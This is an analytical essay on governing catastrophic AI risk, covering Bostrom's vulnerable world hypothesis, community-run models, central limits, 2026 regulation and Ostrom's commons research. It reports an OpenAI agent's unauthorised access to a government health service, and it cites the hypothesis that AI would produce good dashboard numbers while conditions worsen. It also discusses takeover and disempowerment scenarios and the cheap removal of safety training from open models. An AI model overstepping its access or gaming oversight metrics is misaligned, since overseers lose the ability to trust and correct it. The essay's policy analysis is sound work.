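Some people would use a destructive technology on purpose, and shared deliberation would not stop them. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could hardly have kept the secret for long, or confiscated all the world's glass, and somebody would have destroyed a city out of hatred, for ransom, or out of curiosity.

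According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first moves far enough from its present condition. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. In the present condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing forbidden acts, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary enormously, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

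The danger depends on how easy a technology is to use and how much it can destroy. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause such destruction, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because with the worst technologies one person is enough. So even if a thousand communities each made their members far more trustworthy, the world could still be exposed to this risk.

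A sufficiently capable AI model could be a black ball if it gave ordinary people the skills of an expert virologist. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) opposes releasing the weights of such a model because nobody can take them back. The concern also applies to existing models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that in August 2025 an open-weight model from OpenAI scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

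But this argument is about who can get dangerous weights, and community-run models do not always change that. If a fishing cooperative fine-tunes a public model, it gives an attacker little help beyond what he could already get by downloading the original. A movement for community-run AI would raise the risk if it led developers to release more dangerous weights than they otherwise would have, or if many communities held secret weights and guarded them badly. Models too weak to help with a weapon would not add to the risk.

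Limiting dangerous weights to a few holders reduces this risk but does not address another vulnerability Bostrom describes. If a new weapon let whichever side struck first escape retaliation, two frightened superpowers might go to war even though neither wanted to. Bostrom names AI among the technologies that could create such a situation. Having fewer holders would not prevent it, because the danger comes from the incentives of the most powerful ones.

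Bostrom's general remedies are also drastic. To stop individuals, states might need something like a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck-worn device with cameras and microphones, and AI reports suspicious behaviour to the police. To restrain states, the world would need much stronger global governance. Bostrom acknowledges that a world government could become a single point of failure if a bad ideology captured it, which is close to Civic AI's objection to any single scheme of control. He doesn't endorse these measures overall. He leaves the hypothesis open, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

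### Can limited systems survive competition?

Even if every community began with a careful, limited model, competition might remove the limits. Tang and a researcher known online as Plex, who has worked on AI alignment for about a decade, argued about this in a conversation they published in 2025. Tang conceded early on that, at least by default, an agent that pursues its goal without limit beats one that settles for enough. The question was whether some deeper form of cooperation could change that.

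Plex starts from the premise that a more capable agent sees further ahead and can steer events better, including towards situations that give it still more control. If AI systems far above human ability coexist with people, the AI systems will tend to end up in charge unless something protects the people.

Tang cited Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent AIs called Minds run spaceships and look after the humans on board. Plex thinks their society is stable because the Minds share basic values and would unite against any Mind that turned cruel. If they competed for power instead, those that used fewer resources on their passengers would gradually win. A rule that every ship must carry 100,000 humans wouldn't help much, since each Mind would look for the way to comply that used the fewest resources. Tang compared this to requiring everyone to keep a garden and finding that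 some people had used plastic plants.

Plex had three objections to the kami:

- A powerful system with some ability to shape itself would tend to seek clearer thinking and greater influence, so its limits would not last. "Boundedness is an unstable property," plex said.
- Companies can loosen the limits on their AI systems by degrees, and finding out how far they have gone costs much more than hiding it.
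- No authority at the top could punish the companies that went furthest, and they would therefore gain money and influence at the expense of the rest.

The objection about detection seems to me the most important when comparing AI with Ostrom's cases. A Valencian farmer could see from the canal how much water his neighbour took, but nobody can tell by looking at a data centre how many decisions a company has handed to its AI.

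One of Tang's replies was that communities could settle moral questions locally, where they are much easier, and pass disagreements up one level at a time. Tang called this "Elinor Ostrom-style subsidiarity", after the principle that the smallest body able to handle a problem should handle it. Plex worried that every local decision might look sensible while the whole system went wrong, as in a cancer. Subsidiarity also works only if the parties accept the system, so it gives two towns a place to take a dispute but no way to deal with a company that refuses to appear.

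Tang's main precedent was the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out Freon and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Tang argued that if everyone understood that limited AI systems offered better returns, building unlimited ones would come to seem as irresponsible as making Freon, and investors would stay away. Plex answered that unlimited systems would earn more, and that giving up Freon had been cheap because good replacements existed. Tang replied that companies did not have those replacements ready at scale beforehand, and that the treaty's deadline forced companies to develop them.

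Tang's point about the order of events is a good one, because it suggests that regulation can create safer alternatives as well as wait for them. But new refrigerants did the same job as Freon, while a limited AI system would be a poor replacement for the AI that plex expected customers to ask for, one that could build a billion-dollar company without supervision. The Freon phase-out also depended on a worldwide agreement among governments, so if it is a model for AI, it supports central limits, with local communities playing at most a secondary part.

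Tang also replied that technology can make defence easier than attack. Tang supports d/acc, which aims to speed up defensive and decentralised technologies ahead of offensive ones. If defence had a large enough advantage, a limited community would not need to match an unlimited rival, and Tang thinks the problem of rogue builders would become "almost trivially solvable". Until then, Tang proposes that well-defended communities establish the norm and that large players enforce it where attack still has the advantage.

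Better defences would help, but Bostrom warns that for some technologies destruction may keep its advantage over defence however far science advances. Defences also can't stop a company with fewer scruples from taking a careful rival's customers through ordinary competition.

Tang and Plex agreed on more than their argument suggests. Tang accepted that a well-governed community would lose to an "ironclad" that had put its resources into power instead of care, if nobody could punish the ironclad. Plex then said they both wanted a stable system at the top that would stop very bad things and leave people free beneath it, and Tang did not dispute this. Tang later said local moral questions should never go to the very top. These positions are compatible if the top level only prevents catastrophe and leaves questions of value to lower levels, much as the upper body in Valencia divided the river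 without writing each canal's rules. Neither Tang nor Plex explained how to build such a top level.

They also agreed that people have not yet aligned even the algorithms that recommend posts and videos, and should do so before building anything much stronger. Both would consider it a success if humanity found that it could not safely go further and stopped. Plex still expected that powerful AI would need a theory of alignment that holds at any level of capability, but ranked Tang's work on coordination among the most useful approaches plex had seen.

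The prediction that systems will outgrow their limits concerns powerful AI that can shape its own development, which a Hakka translator on a laptop will not do. The commercial pressure already exists, since customers like AI that does whole jobs for them. It affects large developers at least as much, since they compete for the same investors and customers. In Plex's own example of how alignment might fail, a company used one version of its model to build the next and accidentally lost some of what had made the first one friendly.

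The objection therefore applies to any world with several AI developers and no effective enforcement, however many developers there are. It still leaves a gap in the kami proposal, because Civic AI relies on limits to prevent many caring systems from competing until one dominates, and plex expects competition to destroy those limits.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Tang has another reason for thinking that people can keep faster systems in check. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that wheat and farmers domesticated each other, and Tang takes wheat's effect on farmers as an example of how a slower community can align a faster one. Wheat had this influence because farmers needed it for food, so the comparison fails if AI systems, and the institutions that use them, stop needing people.

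*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control this way. People influence economies and governments by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because both depend on them. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and staff the police and army, and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. States funded by oil already depend less on their taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, many more governments could be in that position.

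People can lose influence over decisions without anyone planning it, even if every AI system does what its owner asked. For example, two towns might use AI to award building permits. In one, a residents' committee reviews every decision, which takes a month, while in the other the system decides alone within a minute. Builders move to the faster town, taking jobs and tax revenue with them, until the slower town abolishes its committee. Residents of both towns now have less say, although each town has its own limited model that works as instructed. If the same thing happens in hospitals, banks, courts and armies, the combined loss of influence may be impossible to reverse.

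Bostrom has a category for disasters of this kind, in which many people each do slight damage because they gain from it. He guesses that a private gain of less than 1 per cent of annual income might tempt half the population. The gains from handing work to capable AI could be far larger.

Kulveit and colleagues consider laws that require human oversight of important decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and taxes on AI-generated revenue. They expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps. Countries that restricted AI might fall behind, and the strongest economies could then be those whose people had the least power. Some remedies also move the problem elsewhere. For example, if a government supports everyone whose job has disappeared, citizens depend on the state just when the state needs them less.

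This is a serious problem for a plan that relies on local restraint, but the same paper gives reasons to want something like the kami. It suggests faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI delegates that speak for people's interests. In a conversation with Plex, Tang proposed local dashboards that would track things such as polarisation and show people when AI was pulling society away from what they wanted. Plex thought this would help until AI systems learned to produce good numbers while conditions got worse, and warned that "gradual" could mean only a few years.

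Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People form movements, change their minds and fight over new technologies, and the prospect of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. The criticism is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist, and explain why resistance might fail. But Jedlička is right that they give much more attention to the forces that speed the process up than to those that might stop it. Communities with practice in inspecting and replacing their own models would be one such force, provided they still had some leverage over the companies and governments around them.

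Dependence alone also doesn't make the outcome permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only when people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A town that can replace its model, and could manage for a month without one, still has a way to regain influence, but a town that rents everything from one company may not.

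The full scenario requires AI that can replace people across most of the economy, but milder versions could happen with much less capable AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in how people use current models, suggests that workers will first lose out to teams of people and AI assistants. If the assistants subtly changed the values expressed in the work, and the teams still won because they were faster, economically important work could drift away from what people value long before AI systems acted on their own.

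Many community-run models would reduce dependence on the top two AI companies, but they could also add to the number of interacting agents. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes comments on both risks. One comment described people handing more and more decisions to tools owned by those two companies. In another, a respondent suspected that people would lose track of millions of autonomous agents whose combined behaviour nobody had intended.

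## The case for local models under central limits

Tang and Plex both wanted a stable top level that would prevent catastrophes and leave people free beneath it. Other writers have developed this into a third position, in which communities and professions would govern how people use AI, while a higher level would govern the few abilities whose misuse could be catastrophic. Much of the case comes from two essays, one from the Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains technologists, and one from the political scientist Allison Stanger. The essays differ on whether communities should run their own models.

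### Objections to community ownership

The Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* criticises groups such as the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute. It says these groups want the people most affected by AI to own the computers, the data and small models built for particular tasks. It traces the idea to nineteenth-century anarchists such as Peter Kropotkin and to the American theorist Murray Bookchin, who wanted town assemblies to run the economy and form federations for anything larger. The essay doesn't discuss Tang and Green, but most of its objections apply to their plan too.

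One objection is that nobody has said who counts as the community. Kropotkin and Bookchin could define a community by where people lived, but a model that screens job applications affects applicants in many countries, the employer's staff and the people whose writing it was trained on, and they may have nothing else in common. The institute also expects an organised minority to take over, because the people who come to design meetings are usually activists, academics and professional organisers of participation. The participants in Taiwan's deliberation were mostly graduates, which supports this worry.

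Local models also need someone to pay for computing, set technical standards, settle disputes over data and protect small projects from richer competitors. The institute thinks communities lack the money, skill and legal authority to do this by voluntary agreement. This objection is strong against communities that want to train large models from scratch, but weaker against a town that adapts an existing model and runs it on a laptop.

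The institute adds that a world of small, specialised models would miss public benefits such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. But AlphaFold is itself a specialised model, far smaller than those that run modern chatbots, and it learned from a public database that scientists around the world had filled over decades. Although no town could have assembled the research team, AlphaFold is hardly evidence that useful models must be general.

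### Professions, insurers and buyers

The institute would rather spread authority among bodies that already exist. It borrows from Alexis de Tocqueville, who admired the many associations of nineteenth-century America because each had only limited authority over its members. It also draws on Ostrom's successful cases, in which the people who use a resource and bear the consequences govern it, learn what they need to know by doing so, and have several overlapping ways to catch rule-breakers. The institute concludes that oncologists should govern AI in cancer medicine, because they discover its faults by using it and no central regulator could know those faults beforehand.

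While they worked, farmers in Valencia learned who was cheating, and they also owned the crops that would die if the canal ran dry. When an AI system misreads a scan, the patient suffers most, but an association of oncologists represents the doctors. A reader who commented on the essay raised a related problem, which is that taxi drivers might call a technology unsafe when they mean that it threatens their jobs. Patients and passengers would therefore need some say as well. The institute also describes Valencia's water court as an upper level that sets the baseline rules, although the court applies each canal's own ordinances.

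These bodies would have real powers. A medical licensing board could refuse to certify practices that use tools its members consider unsafe, an insurer could charge more to doctors who ignore professional norms, and a hospital could refuse to buy. None of this needs a new law, and a company that had won over one regulator would still have to satisfy the others. But a large AI company loses almost nothing when a single hospital refuses to buy, so this pressure works best when a whole profession or a big insurer adopts the same standard.

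It also works only on people who have something to lose, and someone who wants to make a pathogen at home has no medical licence or malpractice insurer. The institute accepts this limit and assigns the security of the most capable models' weights, and the thresholds for certain dangerous abilities, to a higher level that needs coordination within or between states. It also accepts that professional bodies cannot end a few companies' control of the most capable models.

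### Stanger's federation of libraries

Stanger wants communities to run their own models. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) argues that the large AI companies already make decisions of constitutional importance in private. The same company trains the model, owns the machines and can change the access rules on its own, and its customers can't take their accumulated conversations to a competitor.

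Her alternative has four parts, which she calls tiering, privacy, federation and portability. Tiering means people would have to prove who and where they are before using the models' most dangerous abilities, much as drivers need a licence, while everything else stayed open to all. Privacy means operators would have to prove what software their machines run, without being able to read what users do on them, as Apple already does with Private Cloud Compute. Federation means local stewards would run the models and connect them through shared technical standards. Portability means users could switch providers and keep their history, as they can keep a phone number when they switch carriers.

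Stanger would start with public libraries, which people trust and which already lend books to one another without a company in charge. Each could host a kami. In her example, a county historical society runs one that covers a century of deeds, newspapers and recorded memories. A resident looking for her grandmother's farm gets answers that cite the box and folder, and when she spots a misdated photograph, her correction goes into the archive. The society retires the model after three years unless its board votes to renew the model's charter.

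Stanger thinks philanthropists could pay for a first group of 100 to 150 institutions, which would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, or roughly $10 million each. The full network would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five years. She compares this with the $700 billion that the largest cloud companies expect to spend on infrastructure this year, and arrives at about 2 per cent. That suggests the country could afford the network, but not that it would be good value. If all the money went to America's 17,000 library outlets, each would get about $3 million to $4.4 million, far more than the price of a laptop that can run a kami. Stanger leaves the derivation of her estimates to a companion essay, so it is hard to tell what the rest of the money would buy.

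"None of this is hypothetical," she writes, citing Taiwan and Warren County, Kentucky, where nearly 8,000 of the county's almost 150,000 residents proposed 4,000 ideas for its future. But Taiwan's deliberation and the Kentucky project were both consultations, and neither involved a community-run model.

The identity check is the part of Stanger's plan that matters most for catastrophic risk, but it is also the least developed. She doesn't say who would decide which abilities are dangerous, and a federation of libraries is poorly placed to test a model's knowledge of virology. Operators could use the check to identify who has access to a dangerous ability, but if they can't read what users do, they won't know whether anyone is abusing it. Stanger may intend top-tier users to give up some privacy as well as anonymity, since she accepts that a powerful system can't be open, anonymous and safe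 for everyone at once.

The check also needs somebody to control access, such as a librarian who asks for identification at the terminal. Nobody will ask for identification from a person who runs a downloaded model at home. Stanger herself reports that laptops with a new Nvidia chip can run a model with 120 billion parameters, which she describes as approaching the ability of the best models.

### What each level would decide

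Neither essay follows a single request through all the levels. Suppose a clinic uses a general model to translate the instructions that patients take home, and somebody else asks the same model how to make a virus spread more easily. Under the middle position, authority might divide like this:

| Level | Translating a patient's instructions | Making a virus spread more easily |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic and its patients | Choose the languages, test the translations and stop using the model if it makes serious mistakes | May block all such requests, but may not permit them |
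| Medical and scientific bodies, insurers | Decide whether a nurse must check every dose | Confirm which researchers have a legitimate need |
| Company or steward running the model | Protects patients' data and fixes faults | Checks identity and refuses everybody else |
| National or international body | Leaves the matter to ordinary privacy and liability law | Tests the model before release and decides who may use the ability |

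The clinic knows more than any national body about which mistranslations confuse its patients, and a mistake would mostly harm people nearby. Its knowledge is of little use for the virus, where a mistake could harm everyone. Each lower level could therefore be allowed to tighten the rule on viruses but never loosen it. That avoids the unilateralist's curse, because a clinic that can only add restrictions can at worst inconvenience its own researchers.

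Many requests are harder to sort. An engineer who asks a model to find security flaws in a town's water pumps needs the same help as someone who wants to attack them. A national body can't easily know whether the engineer works for the town, but the town can. The town could vouch for its engineer if the national body decided what counts as proof and checked that towns weren't vouching for strangers. Local and central authorities would have to work together on such cases rather than simply divide subjects between them.

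### The upper levels in late 2026

The European Union has the clearest legal powers of any existing upper level. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must test such a model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information and access to a model, require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act exempts open-source models from some duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

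The American scheme is voluntary. Under an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, developers may give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models the scheme covers. According to the Center for American Progress, the order followed Anthropic's announcement in April about the cyber dangers of its Mythos model. The government reviewed the detailed framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies in early August but had no plans to publish it (Forlini 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The director of the federal centre for testing AI had resigned in July after three months in the job (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

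On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more permanent arrangement in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants a standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under a federal agency's supervision. AI companies would provide most of its funding, but the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would test the most capable models for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and for signs of deception. Developers would submit models voluntarily at first, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

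Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, preferred a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The White House instead considered a plan close to Hassabis's. A draft executive order then failed to win enough support within the administration, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began to plan a body without government oversight (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but nobody had yet specified how it would enforce its standards.

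On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it has no penalties and leaves enforcement to the companies (PYMNTS, 2026, *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth*). A new government task force is meant to put it into practice. Its head, the director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory body, according to Daws (2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). By early December, Hassabis's proposal had apparently produced no working institution.

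Other governments are adding their own rules. In November, Australia announced a new AI regulator and duties for leading developers to assess risks, report incidents and allow outside evaluation. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that the government was responding to an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to a government health statistics service in June. The upper level is therefore becoming polycentric too, although it has few shared rules so far.

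### Who watches the upper level?

Supporters of community control fear that the largest companies will gain control of the upper level of governance. Stanger compares Hassabis's plan to Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company set up in 2020 as a "Supreme Court" for decisions about posts and funded with more than $200 million. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting or warning the board. Stanger argues that when a company sets up the body meant to oversee it, the company controls that body's remit and can end it at will.

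This criticism is a little unfair to Hassabis, whose proposed body would have had federal supervision and eventually the force of law. It fits the three companies' later plan much better. But Stanger's own remedy has a similar weakness. A federation founded by libraries and unions would be independent of the AI companies, but the companies could ignore its rules unless a law backed them.

Secrecy makes capture harder to detect. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the government largely left out open-source developers when it previewed its framework. A town choosing a base model therefore can't find out what standard the model met, while the big companies can prepare for the review. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework.

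Defenders of central limits can partly justify keeping tests secret. If a body publishes its exact test questions, developers can train their models to pass, which is why Hassabis wants the standards body to develop tests that the companies haven't seen. Publishing questions about pathogens might also help an attacker. But a body can keep its questions secret and still publish who chose them, which abilities they cover, what happens to a model that fails and how a developer can appeal.

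The public could also help make the decisions. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, proposes that citizens share authority over AI rules, help set the agenda and meet regularly over months or years. One of its examples is Porto Alegre, Brazil, where more than 14,000 of the city's 1.3 million residents helped decide each year how to spend over a tenth of the budget. Corruption fell, and interest groups captured the process less often. Most citizens would find a virology test harder to judge than a drainage project, but they could help decide how much risk to accept and who should qualify for access.

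### Can the upper level reach released models?

People who fear the spread of dangerous models object that central limits may come too late. The Harvard chapter explains that regulators usually assume a developer is a sophisticated firm with formal ties to its users, which is not true of someone who publishes weights from a dormitory. It cites Palisade Research, a nonprofit, which found that removing the safety training from even the largest open model cost around $200. The European Commission could order such a model off the market, but the copies on people's computers would remain.

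The usual reply is to test models before release. Hassabis's rules would cover open and closed models from any country. A release that can't be undone deserves more scrutiny than a service the developer can shut down. Governments can also make other steps toward a catastrophe harder, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. These measures can't recall models that have already been published, but they help if those models aren't dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, or if the remaining steps are hard enough to stop most people.

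Even testing before release could miss dangerous models if regulators decide which models to test by comparing them with the most advanced ones. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier and update the threshold as AI improves. The American framework, as the Center for American Progress describes it, covers models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. If that standard rises each year, a model that needed review in 2026 might need none in 2028, although a pathogen it could help make would be just as deadly.

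A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid this problem, but it would cover more models every year as small ones improved. Eventually it might cover the model on the library's laptop. The library would then have to keep the model's weights secure and check its users' identities, or choose a less capable model.

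## Whether catastrophic AI risk resembles the problems Ostrom studied

Tang and the Cosmos Institute use Ostrom's work to argue that communities can help govern AI. How strongly her work supports this argument depends on how closely a dangerous AI model resembles the canals and fisheries she studied.

Ostrom studied common-pool resources such as irrigation water, where what one farmer takes is gone for the next. Model weights differ because copying them leaves the original intact. Safety from an engineered pandemic is a public good, like national defence, rather than a common-pool resource, because nobody can reserve it for paying customers and one person's safety takes nothing from another's. But Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that the computing power, research money and specialists needed to produce safety are scarce, and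 that whoever has them can withhold them.

Ostrom's evidence still applies in part, because the people she studied had to maintain shared resources, such as irrigation canals, as well as limit their use. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) describes how people can free ride either by taking too much from a resource or by contributing too little to its upkeep. AI safety mostly has the second problem. A company that skips expensive tests still benefits from other companies' caution, just as a farmer who never helps clear silt from a canal still benefits when his neighbours do.

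### Five conditions for governing a commons

*The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, 2003) lists five conditions that make a commons easier to govern. People can easily monitor the resource and its use. The resource, the users, the technology and the economy change at a moderate pace. The users meet often and know one another, they can easily keep outsiders away, and they support monitoring and enforcement. Few places meet all five conditions. Which of them AI meets depends on whether one considers a community's everyday use of its model, who holds the weights, or the worst that anyone could do with them.

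| Condition | Everyday use | Possession of the weights | Worst effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitoring | Yes, if the community keeps logs and reads them | Only while a few known holders have copies | No, because attackers hide their preparations |
| Moderate change | Partly, since a community can keep an old version | No | No, since new models add new abilities |
| Close social ties | Often, in a clinic or small town | Few among people who download a file | None between an attacker and distant victims |
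| Cheap exclusion of outsiders | Yes, with passwords | Before release only | No, because nobody can opt out of a pandemic |
| Support for enforcement | Probably | Mixed, since many developers value openness | From almost everyone, which may not be enough |

Communities can monitor everyday use of AI fairly well, and local people may even do it better than experts. Before Canada's northern cod fishery collapsed, government scientists treated the cod as a single stock and relied on figures from the offshore fleet. In the 1980s they thought the stock was recovering, but inshore fishers doubted it because they were catching smaller and smaller fish. This supports Tang and Green's view that the people closest to a problem notice things that distant officials miss. But the fishers had evidence in their own nets, and a town can't find out what a stranger is doing with another copy of its model by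 watching its own.

Technology can change how hard it is to monitor a resource and exclude people from it. Dietz and colleagues give the example of barbed wire, which made it cheap to enforce private property on grazing land. Fishers who spot an unauthorised boat can now alert the others by radio or phone. Companies that rent out computers might help monitor AI by reporting customers who train very large models, but that would not help with a model small enough to run on a laptop.

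The pace of change is a harder problem. Ostrom and colleagues worried about jet skis and similar craft because annual American sales had grown from about 50,000 to more than 150,000 in ten years, and their riders were in conflict with homeowners, fishermen and other boaters. AI has spread much faster than that. A town that chooses to keep running last year's model can't stop attackers from using a newer one.

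Ostrom's communities could also tolerate some cheating, an advantage that isn't among the five conditions. Ostrom and colleagues divide the users of a commons into people who never cooperate, people who cooperate if they can be sure that others won't exploit them, people who cooperate first and hope that others follow, and perhaps a few real altruists. Cooperation can start and spread as long as the first group isn't too large. In Castellón, Ostrom estimated that users took 0.8 per cent of their opportunities to steal water, which was a sign of success. If 0.8 per cent of a thousand communities leaked the weights of a model that could help someone make a pathogen, there would be eight leaks, and a single leak could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

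Self-government may still be possible where these conditions are missing. Dietz and colleagues treat the conditions as something institutions can help create, and they suggest ways to manage without them, such as overlapping institutions and a mixture of markets, government and community rules. But the evidence is strongest for small resources with a long record of successes and failures, whereas the worst effects of AI would be large, and there is little record of them.

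### Why global problems are harder

Ostrom and colleagues did not expect local successes to carry over easily to problems such as climate change. They gave six reasons:

- More people have to agree.
- Cultural differences make it harder to find shared interests.
- The resources affect one another in complicated ways.
- Faster change makes old lessons less useful.
- International rules depend on treaties that governments join voluntarily, so a government can hold out for special treatment.
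- People who ruined a local resource could sometimes move to another, but there is only one globe.

The first reason may be less of an obstacle for AI than for the climate. Six billion people used the atmosphere when the article appeared, while a handful of companies in a few countries build the most capable models. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett argued that inequality between countries can make public goods easier to supply. A country with enough at stake may pay for one even if others contribute nothing. Giving the weights of dangerous models to many communities would lose some of this advantage, because each new holder would also have to agree to the rules and keep them.

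The last reason matters most for catastrophic risk. Communities learn which rules work by trying them, which requires failures they can survive and trace to a cause. The books of fines in Castellón recorded hundreds of small failures a year. A catastrophe gives people no such series to learn from, and years without one are only weak evidence of safety. Suppose a thousand communities hold dangerous weights for ten years and nothing terrible happens. At 95 per cent confidence, this would rule out only an annual risk of catastrophe above about 26 per cent. A risk of 5 per cent a year would be intolerable, yet it would produce ten years without a catastrophe about 60 per cent of the time.

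Smaller accidents can teach people about larger ones. Blomquist and colleagues note that the Three Mile Island nuclear accident led to better safety first in the United States and later contributed to international standards. They see a similar route for AI, in which global rules are built from local and national ones. Lessons from small failures carry over if the big failures have the same causes. The theft of a harmless model's weights would reveal a weakness that might also let someone steal a dangerous model's weights, but a clinic would learn very little about bioterrorism from a mistranslated prescription.

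Where trial and error is too dangerous, Dietz and colleagues favour rules that guard against unlikely but very harmful outcomes, even if the rules seem wasteful in the short run. They also want institutions to stay open to change, because some current beliefs will turn out to be wrong. Both recommendations suit AI, but they conflict when a rule that looks excessive is preventing a catastrophe.

In *Nested externalities and polycentric institutions*, an article about climate change, Ostrom (2010) argued that cities, firms and households should not wait for a treaty before acting, but she also called building a global regime "a necessity". McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentricity in Global Governance*, describes harm to outsiders as a continuing challenge for overlapping authorities. He sees a role for higher authorities in leading, even if that takes some coercion, but warns that too much imposed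 coordination may do harm.

### Sums, best shots and weakest links

Whether a community's caution helps everyone else depends on how separate efforts combine. Economists traditionally assumed that they add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, analysed two other possibilities, in which only the smallest effort counts or only the largest does. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates all three cases with the walls of a city. If the city's safety depends on the builders' total work, their efforts add up. If the enemy climbs over at the lowest point, safety depends on the builder who does the least. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the builder who does the most.

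Barrett used these three classes for problems between countries and added two more: mutual restraint, where the outcome depends on countries not doing something, and coordination, where it depends on their all doing the same thing. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, reproduced his scheme and applied it to superintelligent AI. The AI examples below draw partly on AI Impacts and on Blomquist and colleagues.

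| Class | What decides the outcome | Barrett's example | A comparable AI problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort | Everyone's efforts added together | Slowing climate change | Reducing the total amount of AI-assisted fraud |
| Single best effort | The most successful effort | Defence against asteroids | Discovering how to verify that an AI system is safe |
| Weakest link | The least careful participant | Eradicating a disease | Keeping dangerous weights secret |
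| Mutual restraint | Everyone refraining from something | Not using nuclear weapons | Not racing to build a system that nobody can control |
| Coordination | Everyone choosing the same standard | Measuring time | Using one format for incident reports |

Community governance looks most useful where the efforts of separate communities add up. If half the towns in a country keep AI-generated scams off their local services, fewer people lose money, even if the other half do nothing. The gradual loss of human influence may also be a problem of this kind, because every town that keeps people in charge of its building permits preserves a little of that influence. In the example of two competing towns, though, the careful town eventually gave up its committee, so these efforts add up only as long as towns can keep them going while competing with others.

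Finding a reliable way to verify an AI system is a best-shot problem, since one success could serve everybody. A thousand small projects might try more ideas than one laboratory, but some research needs more money and computing power than any town has. Getting every developer to use the method would then be a weakest-link problem if a single developer could cause a catastrophe by ignoring it. Countries may also not want to share the method, because research that makes AI safer often makes it more capable, as Blomquist and colleagues warn.

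Keeping dangerous model weights secret is close to a pure weakest-link problem. One careless holder can undo everyone else's work, just as one country can prevent the eradication of a disease. According to the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, the world may have eradicated smallpox only because Sudan's long civil war paused. The World Health Organization, which led the campaign, had no authority to stop the fighting.

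Hirshleifer found that people undersupply a public good less in weakest-link problems than when efforts add up, and most when only the best effort counts. If the enemy will come over the lowest part of a wall, a builder can't rely on his neighbours to make up for his own laziness. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in a laboratory and found that free riding was lowest in the weakest-link game and highest in the best-shot game.

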